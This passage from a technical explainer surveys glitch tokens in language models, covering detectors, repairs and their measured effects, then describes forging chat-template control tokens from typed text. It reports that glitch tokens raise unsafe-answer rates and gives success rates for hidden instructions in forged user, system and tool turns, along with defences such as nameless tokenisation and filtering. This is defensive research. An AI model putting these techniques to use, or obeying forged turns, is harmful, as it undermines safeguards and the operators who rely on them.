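| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
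| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo give 0.1 to 1% as the typical share, though some models fall well above or below that range. The figures at the bottom of the table are probably too low. The method never tests more than 2% of the vocabulary, and 83% of the tested tokens failed in Qwen1.5 32B, so more tokens just below the cut-off would probably fail too. Model size has no consistent effect. Gemma 7B had 800 confirmed tokens, fewer than Gemma 2B, which has the same vocabulary, but Llama 2 70B had 32, more than the 7B version.

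### Testing models with secret weights

Computing embedding indicators requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Land and Bartolo instead tested closed models with candidate tokens from related open models. They put the strings in a list of made-up passwords and asked the closed model to reformat the list while copying every entry exactly. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B.

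Anthropic had published a tokeniser for Claude 2 but no weights. Land and Bartolo searched the tokeniser for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because the shorter token is likely to be a leftover fragment. Some of these strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokeniser.

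OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 gave outsiders a much better way to find candidate glitch tokens for GPT-5, which uses the same base vocabulary, o200k. The following month, an independent analyst measured the norms of gpt-oss's embedding rows and used them to choose strings to test on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it.

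Some of the strangest tokens had long rows. The English tokens with the highest norms were ordinary words such as " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7), but Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites also had high norms, roughly 195 to 214. A detector that looks for short rows would miss these Abkhaz and Chinese tokens. Their length is hard to explain if the tokens were unused, since weight decay should have shrunk their rows, and the analyst didn't find a definite reason. Pairs of these rows pointed in more similar directions than usual, so a measure based on direction might still detect them.

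The analyst then asked five OpenAI models, four times each, to translate the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name their language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were probably not too obscure to translate.

The analyst concluded from the correct answers that GPT-5's training data had included those phrases. This is reasonable, because a token's input row can only pick up a phrase's meaning if the token appears in training. However, the correct answers don't establish where the phrases came from. Models recognised a token more often when a search of the code-sharing site GitHub returned more results for it (a rank correlation of 0.448), and some of those results were lists of phrases for moderators to block. OpenAI could have trained on such lists without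 using any pages from adult websites. A token that GPT-5 failed to translate may also have appeared in its training data, but too rarely for the model to learn it.

### Clusters, activations and uncertainty

GlitchHunter, a later detector from Li and colleagues, relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to lie close together in embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, then divides the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups. It tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster on repetition, spelling and length, keeps the clusters where it finds glitch tokens, and builds a new network from those. It repeats this until a round removes nothing, then reports all the remaining tokens.

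Across eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens the tool reported were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' definition (its precision), but it found only 63.2% of all the glitch tokens (its recall). It used 0.54 million tokens of model input and output per model, against 2.03 million for a full scan. The figures for each model give an average time of about 83 minutes, down from 365, though the paper prints an average of 72. Using the same 27% of the effort to test randomly chosen tokens would find about 27% of the glitch tokens, so the clusters do carry useful information.

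GlitchProber examines a model's internal signals while it processes a token. Zhang and colleagues recorded attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier position in the text, and the activations of the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each position separately. In Llama 2, the MLP activations of normal tokens formed a dense group, while those of glitch tokens were scattered. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32.

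GlitchProber picks a random 10% of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat each token. It compresses the model's internal signals for each token into 75 numbers and trains a simple classifier on them to separate the tokens the model repeats correctly from those it doesn't. The classifier then sorts the other 90%. GlitchProber asks the model to repeat each token the classifier flags, and reports those it fails to repeat.

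That last check means every reported token has failed the test, so the tool's 100% precision was guaranteed. Recall, the more informative number, was 64.5%. (The abstract gives 0.86 as the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but these two figures would give 0.78.) GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter on the same machine. Part of its speed advantage over the 27-hour full scan comes from testing only repetition.

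Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, a paper from the AAAI conference, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t, start its answer for it, and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = − the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v. If one answer has probability 1, the entropy is 0. If four answers each have probability 1/4, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

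Calculating this for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token c, works out the gradient of the entropy with respect to c's embedding, and uses that to predict the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

estimated H(t) = H(c) + gradient · (e_t − e_c)

The vectors e_t and e_c are the embeddings of tokens t and c. The estimate approximates the change in entropy as a straight line, which is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays close to c. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest real entropy, and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch only if the model's top choice is wrong under three different prompts.

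Wu and colleagues compared detectors by counting the glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens each proposed. Over ten models, GlitchMiner found 980 on average and Land and Bartolo's indicators found 886. More than a third of that lead came from one model, Llama 2 7B, where the counts were 532 and 186. The indicators found slightly more on Qwen2.5, with 1,893 against 1,839, and more in the first 1,000 on Llama 3.1. For a quick scan, sorting a table by norm is nearly as good as a search that needs gradients. GlitchMiner also looks for high entropy, so it may miss a token for which the model always gives the same wrong word with high certainty.

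GlitchQuiz needs only text, not a model's internal signals, so a tester can also use it on closed models if there is a list of tokens to try. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) presented it at the USENIX Security conference in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, as a set of tasks inspired by how people learn language. It uses the same three tasks as GlitchHunter, with more varied wording. Tang and colleagues report that GlitchQuiz outperforms earlier detectors and that glitch tokens can weaken the safety behaviour of many models, including commercial ones.

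These results are not a sound basis for ranking the detectors, because each team decided for itself which tokens counted as glitches. GlitchHunter's recall was 63% in its developers' tests and 26.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, an average of only 83 of GlitchHunter's first 2,000 tokens were glitches, though that measure disadvantages a tool that produces a set of tokens instead of a ranking.

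Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner from NVIDIA, offers a quick check of a deployed model. Its glitch probe sends the model a fixed list of known glitch tokens, mostly from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabularies. A failure is worth investigating, but a pass means little if the model uses a different tokeniser, because that tokeniser will probably split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into ordinary pieces. A better list would come from the model's own vocabulary.

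### Why the counts differ so much

In the GlitchPatch paper, Tang and colleagues label between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo confirm. Newer models haven't become that much worse. The range is even wider for a single model, Llama 2 7B, which four of the teams tested:

| Counted by | What a token had to fail | Glitch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
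| Land and Bartolo | Under 1% probability in all three prompts, shortlist only | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Top choice wrong in all three prompts, first 2,000 tokens only | 532 | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Any one of repetition, spelling and length | about 2,300 | 7.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One repetition prompt | 6,425 | 20.1% |

(The third figure is calculated from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and its recall.) Land and Bartolo used the plain model and the others used its chat version, which may account for some of the gap. But the last two rows are both for the chat version, and a single repetition prompt still produced almost three times as many failures as three separate tasks. Li and colleagues started the model's answer for it, with words such as "Here is the repeated string", while Zhang and colleagues did not. The wording of the request can evidently matter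 more than the number of tasks.

Tang and colleagues checked how far their own count depends on the choice of tasks. They took the results of their full scan and counted the glitch tokens again under two narrower definitions. As shares of the vocabulary, the results for five of their ten models are:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
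| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Across all ten models, 45% of the glitch tokens pass the repetition test and are listed only because the model misspelled them or miscounted their characters. Between 15 and 29% fail only the counting task. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures are largely due to the tokens themselves, since models correctly count the characters in at least 80% of each vocabulary. This evidence is inconclusive, because long tokens are presumably harder to count however well the model has learned them.

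Comparing the two Llama models suggests that counting ability plays a large part. The models share a vocabulary, yet 5,447 tokens fail only the counting task in the 8B model and 2,390 in the 70B model. The numbers that fail repetition are much closer, at 11,733 and 10,049.

The choice of tasks therefore explains only a factor of about two. With repetition alone, Tang and colleagues' rate for Llama 3.1 8B is still 21 times what Land and Bartolo found for Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues tested every entry in the vocabulary, including the partial characters that Land and Bartolo set aside, but Llama 3.1 has only 1,224 of those, so they could account for at most about a tenth of the failures. Land and Bartolo's 2% shortlist can't be the main reason either, because when they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, only 0.4% of it failed.

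The remaining difference comes mostly from how strictly each team marked the answers. Tang and colleagues gave the model one instruction to repeat the string and required a byte-for-byte match. Land and Bartolo gave it repeated examples and three prompts, which varied in quotation marks and spacing because models often leave out a token's leading space. They then passed any token that reached a probability of 1% even once. A token that the model usually repeats with a small error therefore fails Tang and colleagues' test but passes Land and Bartolo's.

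The low figure is the better estimate of how many tokens a model has barely learned, and the list of those tokens is short enough for a developer to screen inputs against. The high figure includes many tokens that the model understands but can't reliably copy, spell or measure. These failures still matter for product names and database fields.

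## Repairing glitch tokens

Developers can prevent under-trained tokens with little effort before training, while they can still change the vocabulary or the data. After training, removing a token can change how the tokeniser splits ordinary words, so most repairs keep the vocabulary and change how the model receives or processes the faulty token.

### Prevention before training

Training the tokeniser and the model on the same text helps a great deal, as the low count for GPT-NeoX-20B suggests, but clean-up software can still remove some strings before the model is trained. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a count of how often each of 131,072 vocabulary entries occurred in the training data. A large group never occurred. Some were digits in Indic scripts such as Devanagari. Others stood for tab-indented code and Windows line endings,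 which an earlier clean-up step had erased. The developers fixed the data without changing the vocabulary, and the tab and line-ending tokens then reached full coverage. Their rule is to repeat the count before training whenever the tokeniser or the clean-up changes. Very low counts are worth reviewing too, because a search for zeros alone would miss a rare fragment like " practition".

Better data can't do much for such fragments. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, remove them while the tokeniser is still learning its merges. After each merge, their program calculates a ratio for both of the tokens that it joined:

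ratio(x) = (occurrences of the merged pair) / (all occurrences of x)

If the ratio reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, token x rarely occurs outside the new token, and the program deletes it. For example, it deletes "entucky" once "Kentucky" has a token. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "lo" occurs nine times and is followed by "w" in eight of them. The ratio is 0.89, so the program keeps "lo" at a threshold of 0.9 but deletes it at 0.8. Training continues until the vocabulary is full, so more useful tokens fill the freed slots. To encode text, the tokeniser repeats the merges and deletions in the order it learned them.

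Translation models that used these vocabularies did about as well as models with ordinary BPE. Many of the deleted tokens would probably have been under-trained, judging by their short embeddings in the ordinary model. The abstract says the method "eliminates under-trained tokens", but the experiments support only the claim that it reduces their number. Chizhov and colleagues also measured only embedding lengths and did not test whether a model could repeat the tokens.

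Other preventive measures depend on where the rare tokens come from. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and pieces of them make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2, and recommends limiting the influence of large code repositories on the tokeniser. The Indic-language tokeniser in *MUTANT* (2025) uses the last 10% of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases. Compared with a model using plain BPE, a small model trained with this tokeniser had far fewer tokens close to a set of deliberately unused ones. Adding a language to an existing model can reintroduce the problem. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that appending Estonian tokens from a separate tokeniser gave Llama 3 more low-frequency entries than continuing BPE training from its own vocabulary.

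Developers can also trim the vocabulary of a finished model, usually to save memory. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026), a paper on trimming models for phones and other devices, cites work by Ushio and colleagues, who removed the entries that never occurred in text from the target language and kept the model's accuracy without retraining. Their models used a tokeniser without merges. With BPE, a trimmed token may be needed to form a longer one. The COMPACT method deletes rare tokens together with the merge rules that produce them. Chizhov and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at trimming BPE vocabularies that in some cases increased the number of tokens in a text by over 13%.

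### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, one of the detectors, can also correct a model's activations as it runs. Zhang and colleagues record the MLP activations for a sample of normal tokens and look for two kinds of neuron: those that are active for more than 99% of the sample, and those that are never active. When a glitch token arrives, the software adjusts both:

- usually active neurons: new value = old value + β
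- never active neurons: new value = old value / α

It calculates β and α from the average differences between glitch tokens and normal ones. In Llama 2, it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

This repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens in five models, from 38% in Mistral to 63% in Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 2's general abilities after the repair, and after ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 examples of repeating a string:

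| Benchmark | Original | GlitchProber | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.5% | 30.1% | 23.8% |
| HumanEval (code, one attempt) | 12.9% | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.3% | 41.7% | 22.9% |

The repaired model lost a fifth of its coding score, although its mathematics and coding were described as comparable with the original's. Fine-tuning was much worse, and left the model scoring below the 25% that guessing would earn on MMLU's four-option questions.

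GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues presented in the same USENIX paper as the GlitchQuiz detector, edits a glitch token's embedding row by mixing it with the rows of nearby normal tokens. It needs no training and doesn't slow the model down when it runs, but in a model with tied embeddings the edit also changes how the model scores that token as output. A mixture of neighbouring rows seems unlikely to contain the spelling of an unusual username, which may limit how many tokens the method can fix.

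Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trained component, an adapter, to the MLP in the model's later layers. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + λ × (α / r) × A × B

where A and B are narrow matrices that together add less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. The constants α and r are both 4, so that factor is 1. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 if it doesn't, so a prompt without one runs through the original model. A single glitch token switches the adapter on for the whole prompt. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% on five models and only a small loss of speed, from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

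### Why deleting the merge rule backfires

All three methods need access to the model's internals. Many companies would rather not alter a model they have already tested, so in October 2026 Tang and colleagues proposed GlitchPatch, which changes only the token IDs fed to the model. Models cope fairly well with non-canonical tokenisations, so several well-trained tokens may work better than one badly trained token for the same text.

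The obvious way to get those pieces is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, but this broke more tokens than it fixed in both models tested. Tang and colleagues tried it on every glitch token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 37% and 41% of them, but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous. In Llama, it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

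For example, Qwen3.8 has a glitch token "rastructure", which is also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokeniser can't build the longer token and splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead. The model then fails the test on a word it used to handle. Deleting the rules one or two levels further down broke still more normal tokens without consistently repairing more glitch tokens.

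GlitchPatch avoids this damage by leaving the tokeniser unchanged. The merging loop runs as usual, and "Infrastructure" comes out as one token. The software replaces the ID for "rastructure" only if it remains after merging, and the replacement IDs decode to the same bytes.

The replacement has to suit the particular token. When Tang and colleagues undid the last merge for every glitch token, they fixed 38 to 44% of the tokens in three models. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes fixed 32 to 36% under their normal length limit and 48 to 54% without a limit.

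### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

The search runs once, before the model is deployed. For each glitch token, the program considers the ways of splitting its bytes into tokens that passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks (repeating, spelling and counting). These tokens don't have to come from the original merges. Limiting the search to pieces from those merges reduced the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.5% to 73.8%.

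Running the full tests on every candidate would take too long, so the program first gives each one a rough score. It uses three short prompts to estimate how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces:

J = (sum of the pieces' failure rates) + 0.5 × (sum of the pairs' failure rates) + 0.02 × (tokens added)

The eight candidates with the lowest J go on to the full tests. Each must pass three check prompts, one per task. The program then compares how the model does on 12 further prompts with the original token and with the candidate, and calculates the candidate's utility:

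U = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 × (passes broken) / (original passes) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8

Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and two candidates have passed the check prompts:

| Candidate | Tokens added | Fixed | Broken | Calculation | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.583 − 0.500 − 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Four pieces | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.500 − 0 − 0.008 | 0.49 |

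The four-piece candidate is chosen even though it fixes fewer failures, because breaking something that worked is heavily penalised. Length has little effect on the choice, but no replacement may add more than eight tokens.

The winner must have a utility above 0.05 and then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because if it kept trying candidates, one would eventually pass by chance. The formula can't score a token if the model fails all 12 prompts with it, because it would have to divide by the number of original passes, which is zero. GlitchPatch leaves these tokens unrepaired, but they make up only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

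The result is a table of replacement rules. The software encodes each request normally, looks up each token ID in the table and replaces those that have a rule. This added less than 0.1% to the average response time when one request in ten contained a listed token. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours per model on eight A100 processors. Each table is valid only for one version of one model, so the operator has to rebuild it after any fine-tuning. The operator also has to be able to send token IDs to the model, so customers of a text-only service cannot use this method.

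### What it fixed

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. The average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task fell from 14.88% to 2.27%.

No normal token got worse in any model, but the design guarantees this. The table contains no normal tokens, so a test prompt without a glitch token produces the same IDs as before and, with the same model and settings, the same answer. If a prompt contains a glitch token, the rest of the answer could still change. On four general benchmarks, 489 questions triggered a rule. Five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so the side effects seem small.

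In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no alternative path because they were single bytes or other short units with no usable way to divide them within the vocabulary. The program fixed tokens more often when they had more alternatives, from 85.4% of those with one to three to 98.7% of those with more than 50. Another 7.5% of the glitch tokens had at least one alternative but stayed broken, mostly because none scored well enough.

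The final tests use different wording from the search prompts but measure the same three skills. Tang and colleagues' three practical tasks are therefore a better guide to everyday use. On these, average accuracy in five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%:

| Task | Original | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a named thing | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Exact copying | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
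| Code identifiers | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |

This is a large improvement, though almost a third of the answers are still wrong. Even if a token passes three short tests, the model may not be able to use it reliably.

### Why the older repairs did worse in a new test

Tang and colleagues also ran the three earlier methods on their ten models, with much lower results than the developers of two of them had reported:

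| Method | What it changes | Developers' figure | Tang and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations | 50.06% | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | embedding rows | no comparable rate | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | gated adapter | 86.88% | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | input IDs | 85.10% | (same test) |

The choice of models explains at most part of this difference. Both older figures come from five small models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, but Fan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is among the ten. They report a repair rate of 95.1% for it, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.1%.

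The tasks differ too. Both older figures are for repetition alone, whereas Tang and colleagues also required correct spelling and counting. This difference is probably not the main cause either, because when they narrowed the results to tokens that fail repetition, the averages dropped slightly further, to 68.3% for GlitchCleaner and 22.9% for GlitchProber.

For GlitchCleaner, a more likely reason is that Fan and colleagues trained the adapter on the same tokens and prompt templates they used to test it. Training on the same tokens is reasonable, since the adapter is meant to repair a known list. Reusing the prompts is a bigger problem, because the adapter may have learned to answer only one particular question. Fan and colleagues also left out partial characters and unreachable tokens, which Tang and colleagues included.

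The GlitchCleaner paper's comparison with GlitchProber is weak for another reason. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from the GlitchProber paper, which used a different list of glitch tokens. The numbers of tokens they list as repaired by GlitchProber match those rates multiplied by the totals in their own list, so the two methods were not tested on the same set of tokens.

The newer comparison tested all the methods on the same tokens, so it is the better basis for ranking them. But GlitchPatch's developers ran it, and they had to choose the settings for the competing methods. The same two lead authors created GlitchEdit, so they had less reason to underrate that one. GlitchPatch's 85.10% also comes from its own developers, and it too could be lower in someone else's test.

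### Effects on safety

The USENIX paper, which links glitch tokens to unsafe answers, reports that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of such answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. Tang and colleagues informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The GlitchPatch paper includes a smaller safety test, with 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and glitch tokens sampled at random. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers, and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

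| Model | Original | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

Tang and colleagues say this test follows the earlier one, but its starting rate is only about a quarter as high. The models differ, and random sampling picks typical glitch tokens, whereas a more selective test would pick harmful ones. The 96.36% is therefore best read as what can happen under conditions that suit an attacker, and the 23.4% as closer to the effect of a glitch token chosen at random. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

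GlitchPatch's result is also the better evidence that the tokens themselves cause the problem. The repair changes only the token IDs and leaves the text of the request intact, so the wording can't account for the drop of 17 percentage points.

Yeung, writing for HiddenLayer in May 2026, argues that the impact of glitch tokens is now "often minimal" because modern training pipelines mitigate many of the problems. Yeung gives no measurements, and the 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, is hard to reconcile with this claim. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a glitch token. Yeung describes many of today's glitch tokens as having embeddings of length zero, while Tang and colleagues sampled from their own much broader list. There is too little public evidence on the leading closed models to say who is right about them.

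A high repair rate doesn't guarantee a safer model. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left 15.6% of the answers unsafe, compared with 8.8% for GlitchEdit. An operator who installs any of these repairs for safety reasons should measure the rate of unsafe answers before and after.

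## Control tokens forged from ordinary text

Some vocabulary entries almost never appear in a model's training data, but control tokens appear in every conversation it is fine-tuned on, and the model learns to treat them as boundaries between speakers. Anyone who can produce a control token's ID by typing can therefore make part of their text look like a message from someone else.

### One encoder for two jobs

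A conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open-weight models. The chat template then turns this list into one string. The sample templates in Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* do this with a short loop that writes an opening marker, the role, the content and a closing marker for each message.

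Tool results reach the model the same way. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes how the model writes a request, and the application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a message with the role "tool". The template then puts a pair of markers around the result, which may be a web page or an e-mail written by a stranger.

Next, the tokeniser encodes the whole string. Before any merging, it searches the text for the names of control tokens, which it keeps in a separate table, and replaces each name with its ID. It has to do this because the template inserts control tokens as text. But the tokeniser has no record of which text came from the template and which from a message, so it also converts any control token names inside the messages.

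For example, suppose the toy vocabulary from the first section also has a control token with ID 9 and the name "owl", and the template puts one before and one after each message. (Real control tokens have names that nobody would type by accident.) The message "low" becomes the string "owllowowl", which encodes to [9, 6, 9]. If a user sends "owllow" instead, the string is "owlowllowowl" and the IDs are [9, 9, 6, 9]. The second 9 came from the user, but it is the same integer as the template's markers.

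Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the condition for safety precisely. Let E be the function that encodes message text and C the set of control IDs that the template uses. Forgery is impossible if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write

In words, no text may encode to a sequence that contains a control ID. The toy system violates this condition when t = "owl". An attacker needs only text access to exploit such a failure, and the names of an open-weight model's control tokens are public. Mistral AI's documentation page *Control Tokens* lists better resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) as a benefit of control tokens, but that benefit depends on ordinary text never encoding to a control ID.

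### The audit of 256 tokenisers

Yang and colleagues checked how often the condition holds. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site and dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenisers would not load without running the developer's code. For each of the remaining 256, they ran sample conversations through the template to see which control tokens it produced, then put the names of those tokens in a user message. They tried each name alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and in several Unicode forms.

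All 256 tokenisers turned at least one of these texts into a control ID, and 99.6% also did so through the function that serving software normally calls to apply the template.

The usual advice is to turn on the split_special_tokens option, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* explains that the tokeniser then splits a control token's name into ordinary pieces instead of giving it its reserved ID. The option applies to everything in an encoding call, so the software must encode messages separately from the template to avoid splitting the template's own markers.

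Even with the option on, control tokens could still be forged from ordinary text in 56.6% of the tokenisers. The rate was 85% for Qwen's tokenisers, 82% for Nvidia's, 72% for DeepSeek's, and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The option covers only tokens that the developer has flagged as "special". If a developer adds a token without that flag, the tokeniser still matches its whole name and gives it one ID. The most common unflagged tokens were the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

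Developers may leave the flag off these tokens because it also affects decoding. Software often skips special tokens when it converts a model's output to text, but an application needs the tool-call markers in that text to know which tool to run. Whatever the reason, the option doesn't protect the part of the conversation where an AI agent reads strangers' text.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second census, found similar results. It grouped the 400 most downloaded chat models into 67 configurations with identical tokeniser behaviour. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could insert.

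### Giving control tokens no name

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to use control tokens that have an ID and an embedding but no name that the encoder for messages can recognise. They call this nameless tokenisation. It works in four steps:

1. Make a copy of the tokeniser, empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the component that automatically inserts markers such as start-of-text. The vocabulary and merges stay the same.
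2. Run the chat template with a placeholder instead of each message.
3. Cut the resulting string wherever the template wrote a control token's name, and insert the ID for that token directly.
4. Put the messages back and use the copy to encode each stretch of text between two control tokens.

In step 3 of the toy system, the template's two markers both become 9. In step 4, the copy encodes "owllow" as [1, 2, 0, 6], so the model receives [9, 1, 2, 0, 6, 9]. This sequence preserves every character of the user's message but splits the user's "owl" into three single-letter tokens.

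Step 4 encodes template text and message text together where they touch, so the same merges happen as before. On prompts without attacks, the method produced the same token IDs as standard tokenisation for all five models tested.

Emptying the table is enough only if ordinary merges can't produce a control ID. Zhan and colleagues, who use a similar encoder, found an exception in Kimi-K2, whose base vocabulary includes the IDs of five tool markers. For that model, their encoder excludes those five tokens and picks the shortest encoding of the text that uses only the others. Such an encoding always exists because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes.

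They also warn that calling the merging code directly to bypass the table skips the preparation of the text. This shortcut drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji, all without an error message, but it works on the plain English strings that a developer would probably test.

### What filters cost

Many services filter message text instead. Yang and colleagues compared three filters, which delete control-token names, replace them with a neutral word, or rewrite them in lookalike characters. The filters blocked all 16,415 variations on control-token names that the researchers generated. With no defence, 27.3% of the variations produced a control ID, and 5.1% did with split_special_tokens on.

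The filters work by changing what the user wrote, which is a problem for, say, a developer asking for help with a log file that contains the markers. To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that include control-token names. The model had to copy the block, give the first marker, count the markers or replace them all with another word.

| Treatment of message text | Correct answers |
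|---|---|
| Standard tokenisation | 8.5% |
| Delete the names | 2.2% |
| Replace with a neutral word | 23.0% |
| Rewrite in lookalike characters | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenisation | 59.9% |

The score for standard tokenisation is low partly because a model that copies a control token may end its own turn. The questions are artificial, so they don't measure how often real users need such text. For a service whose users never discuss chat templates, the filters have almost no downside, since accuracy on ordinary tasks was between 88.6% and 89.1% under every treatment.

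### How much the ID adds to a forgery

Nameless tokenisation also lets researchers separate two possible causes of a successful forgery, the control ID and the marker's appearance as text. Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and hid an instruction in the text to reply with a fixed string. The system message described the task and gave no warning about hidden instructions. These are the average rates at which the models obeyed:

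| How the instruction arrived | Standard tokenisation | Nameless tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| With no marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| After misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| In a forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| In a forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| In a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For the forged user turn, adding text that looks like a marker raises the plain instruction's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and using the marker's real token ID adds only another 7.1. This suggests that preventing forged IDs does little to stop the attack.

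The effects varied widely by model and by instruction. The plain instruction already worked on gpt-oss-20b 98% of the time and on Qwen3.8-27B 90% of the time, so a marker could add little. Ministral 3 8B followed it only 3% of the time, but the marker's appearance added 64 percentage points and the ID another 33. With a second hidden instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, plain text succeeded 85% of the time and the ID added nothing on average.

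The fall from 33.1% to 7.4% for forged tool results comes from Qwen, whose rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. Ministral, the only other model of the five with a tool role in its template, almost never obeyed a forged result under either method. Qwen obeyed the plain instruction far more often than it obeyed a forged tool result under either method, so forging one was a poor choice of attack in this test. Still, the fall in Qwen's rate suggests that it relies on the IDs to recognise a tool result.

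Nameless tokenisation raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 25.7% to 90.9%, but fell in Qwen from 100% to 71.3%. Yang and colleagues explain that without the control IDs, the forged text stays inside the user's current turn, which is the one the model is answering. All three filters also raised the average, to between 60 and 65%. The 68.0% rate under nameless tokenisation is only a little above the 62.4% for the plain instruction, so the defence mainly removes a disadvantage that the attacker had created by choosing this forgery. An operator whose model ignores forged system turns is still worse off with the defence.

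### When the model has a reason to resist

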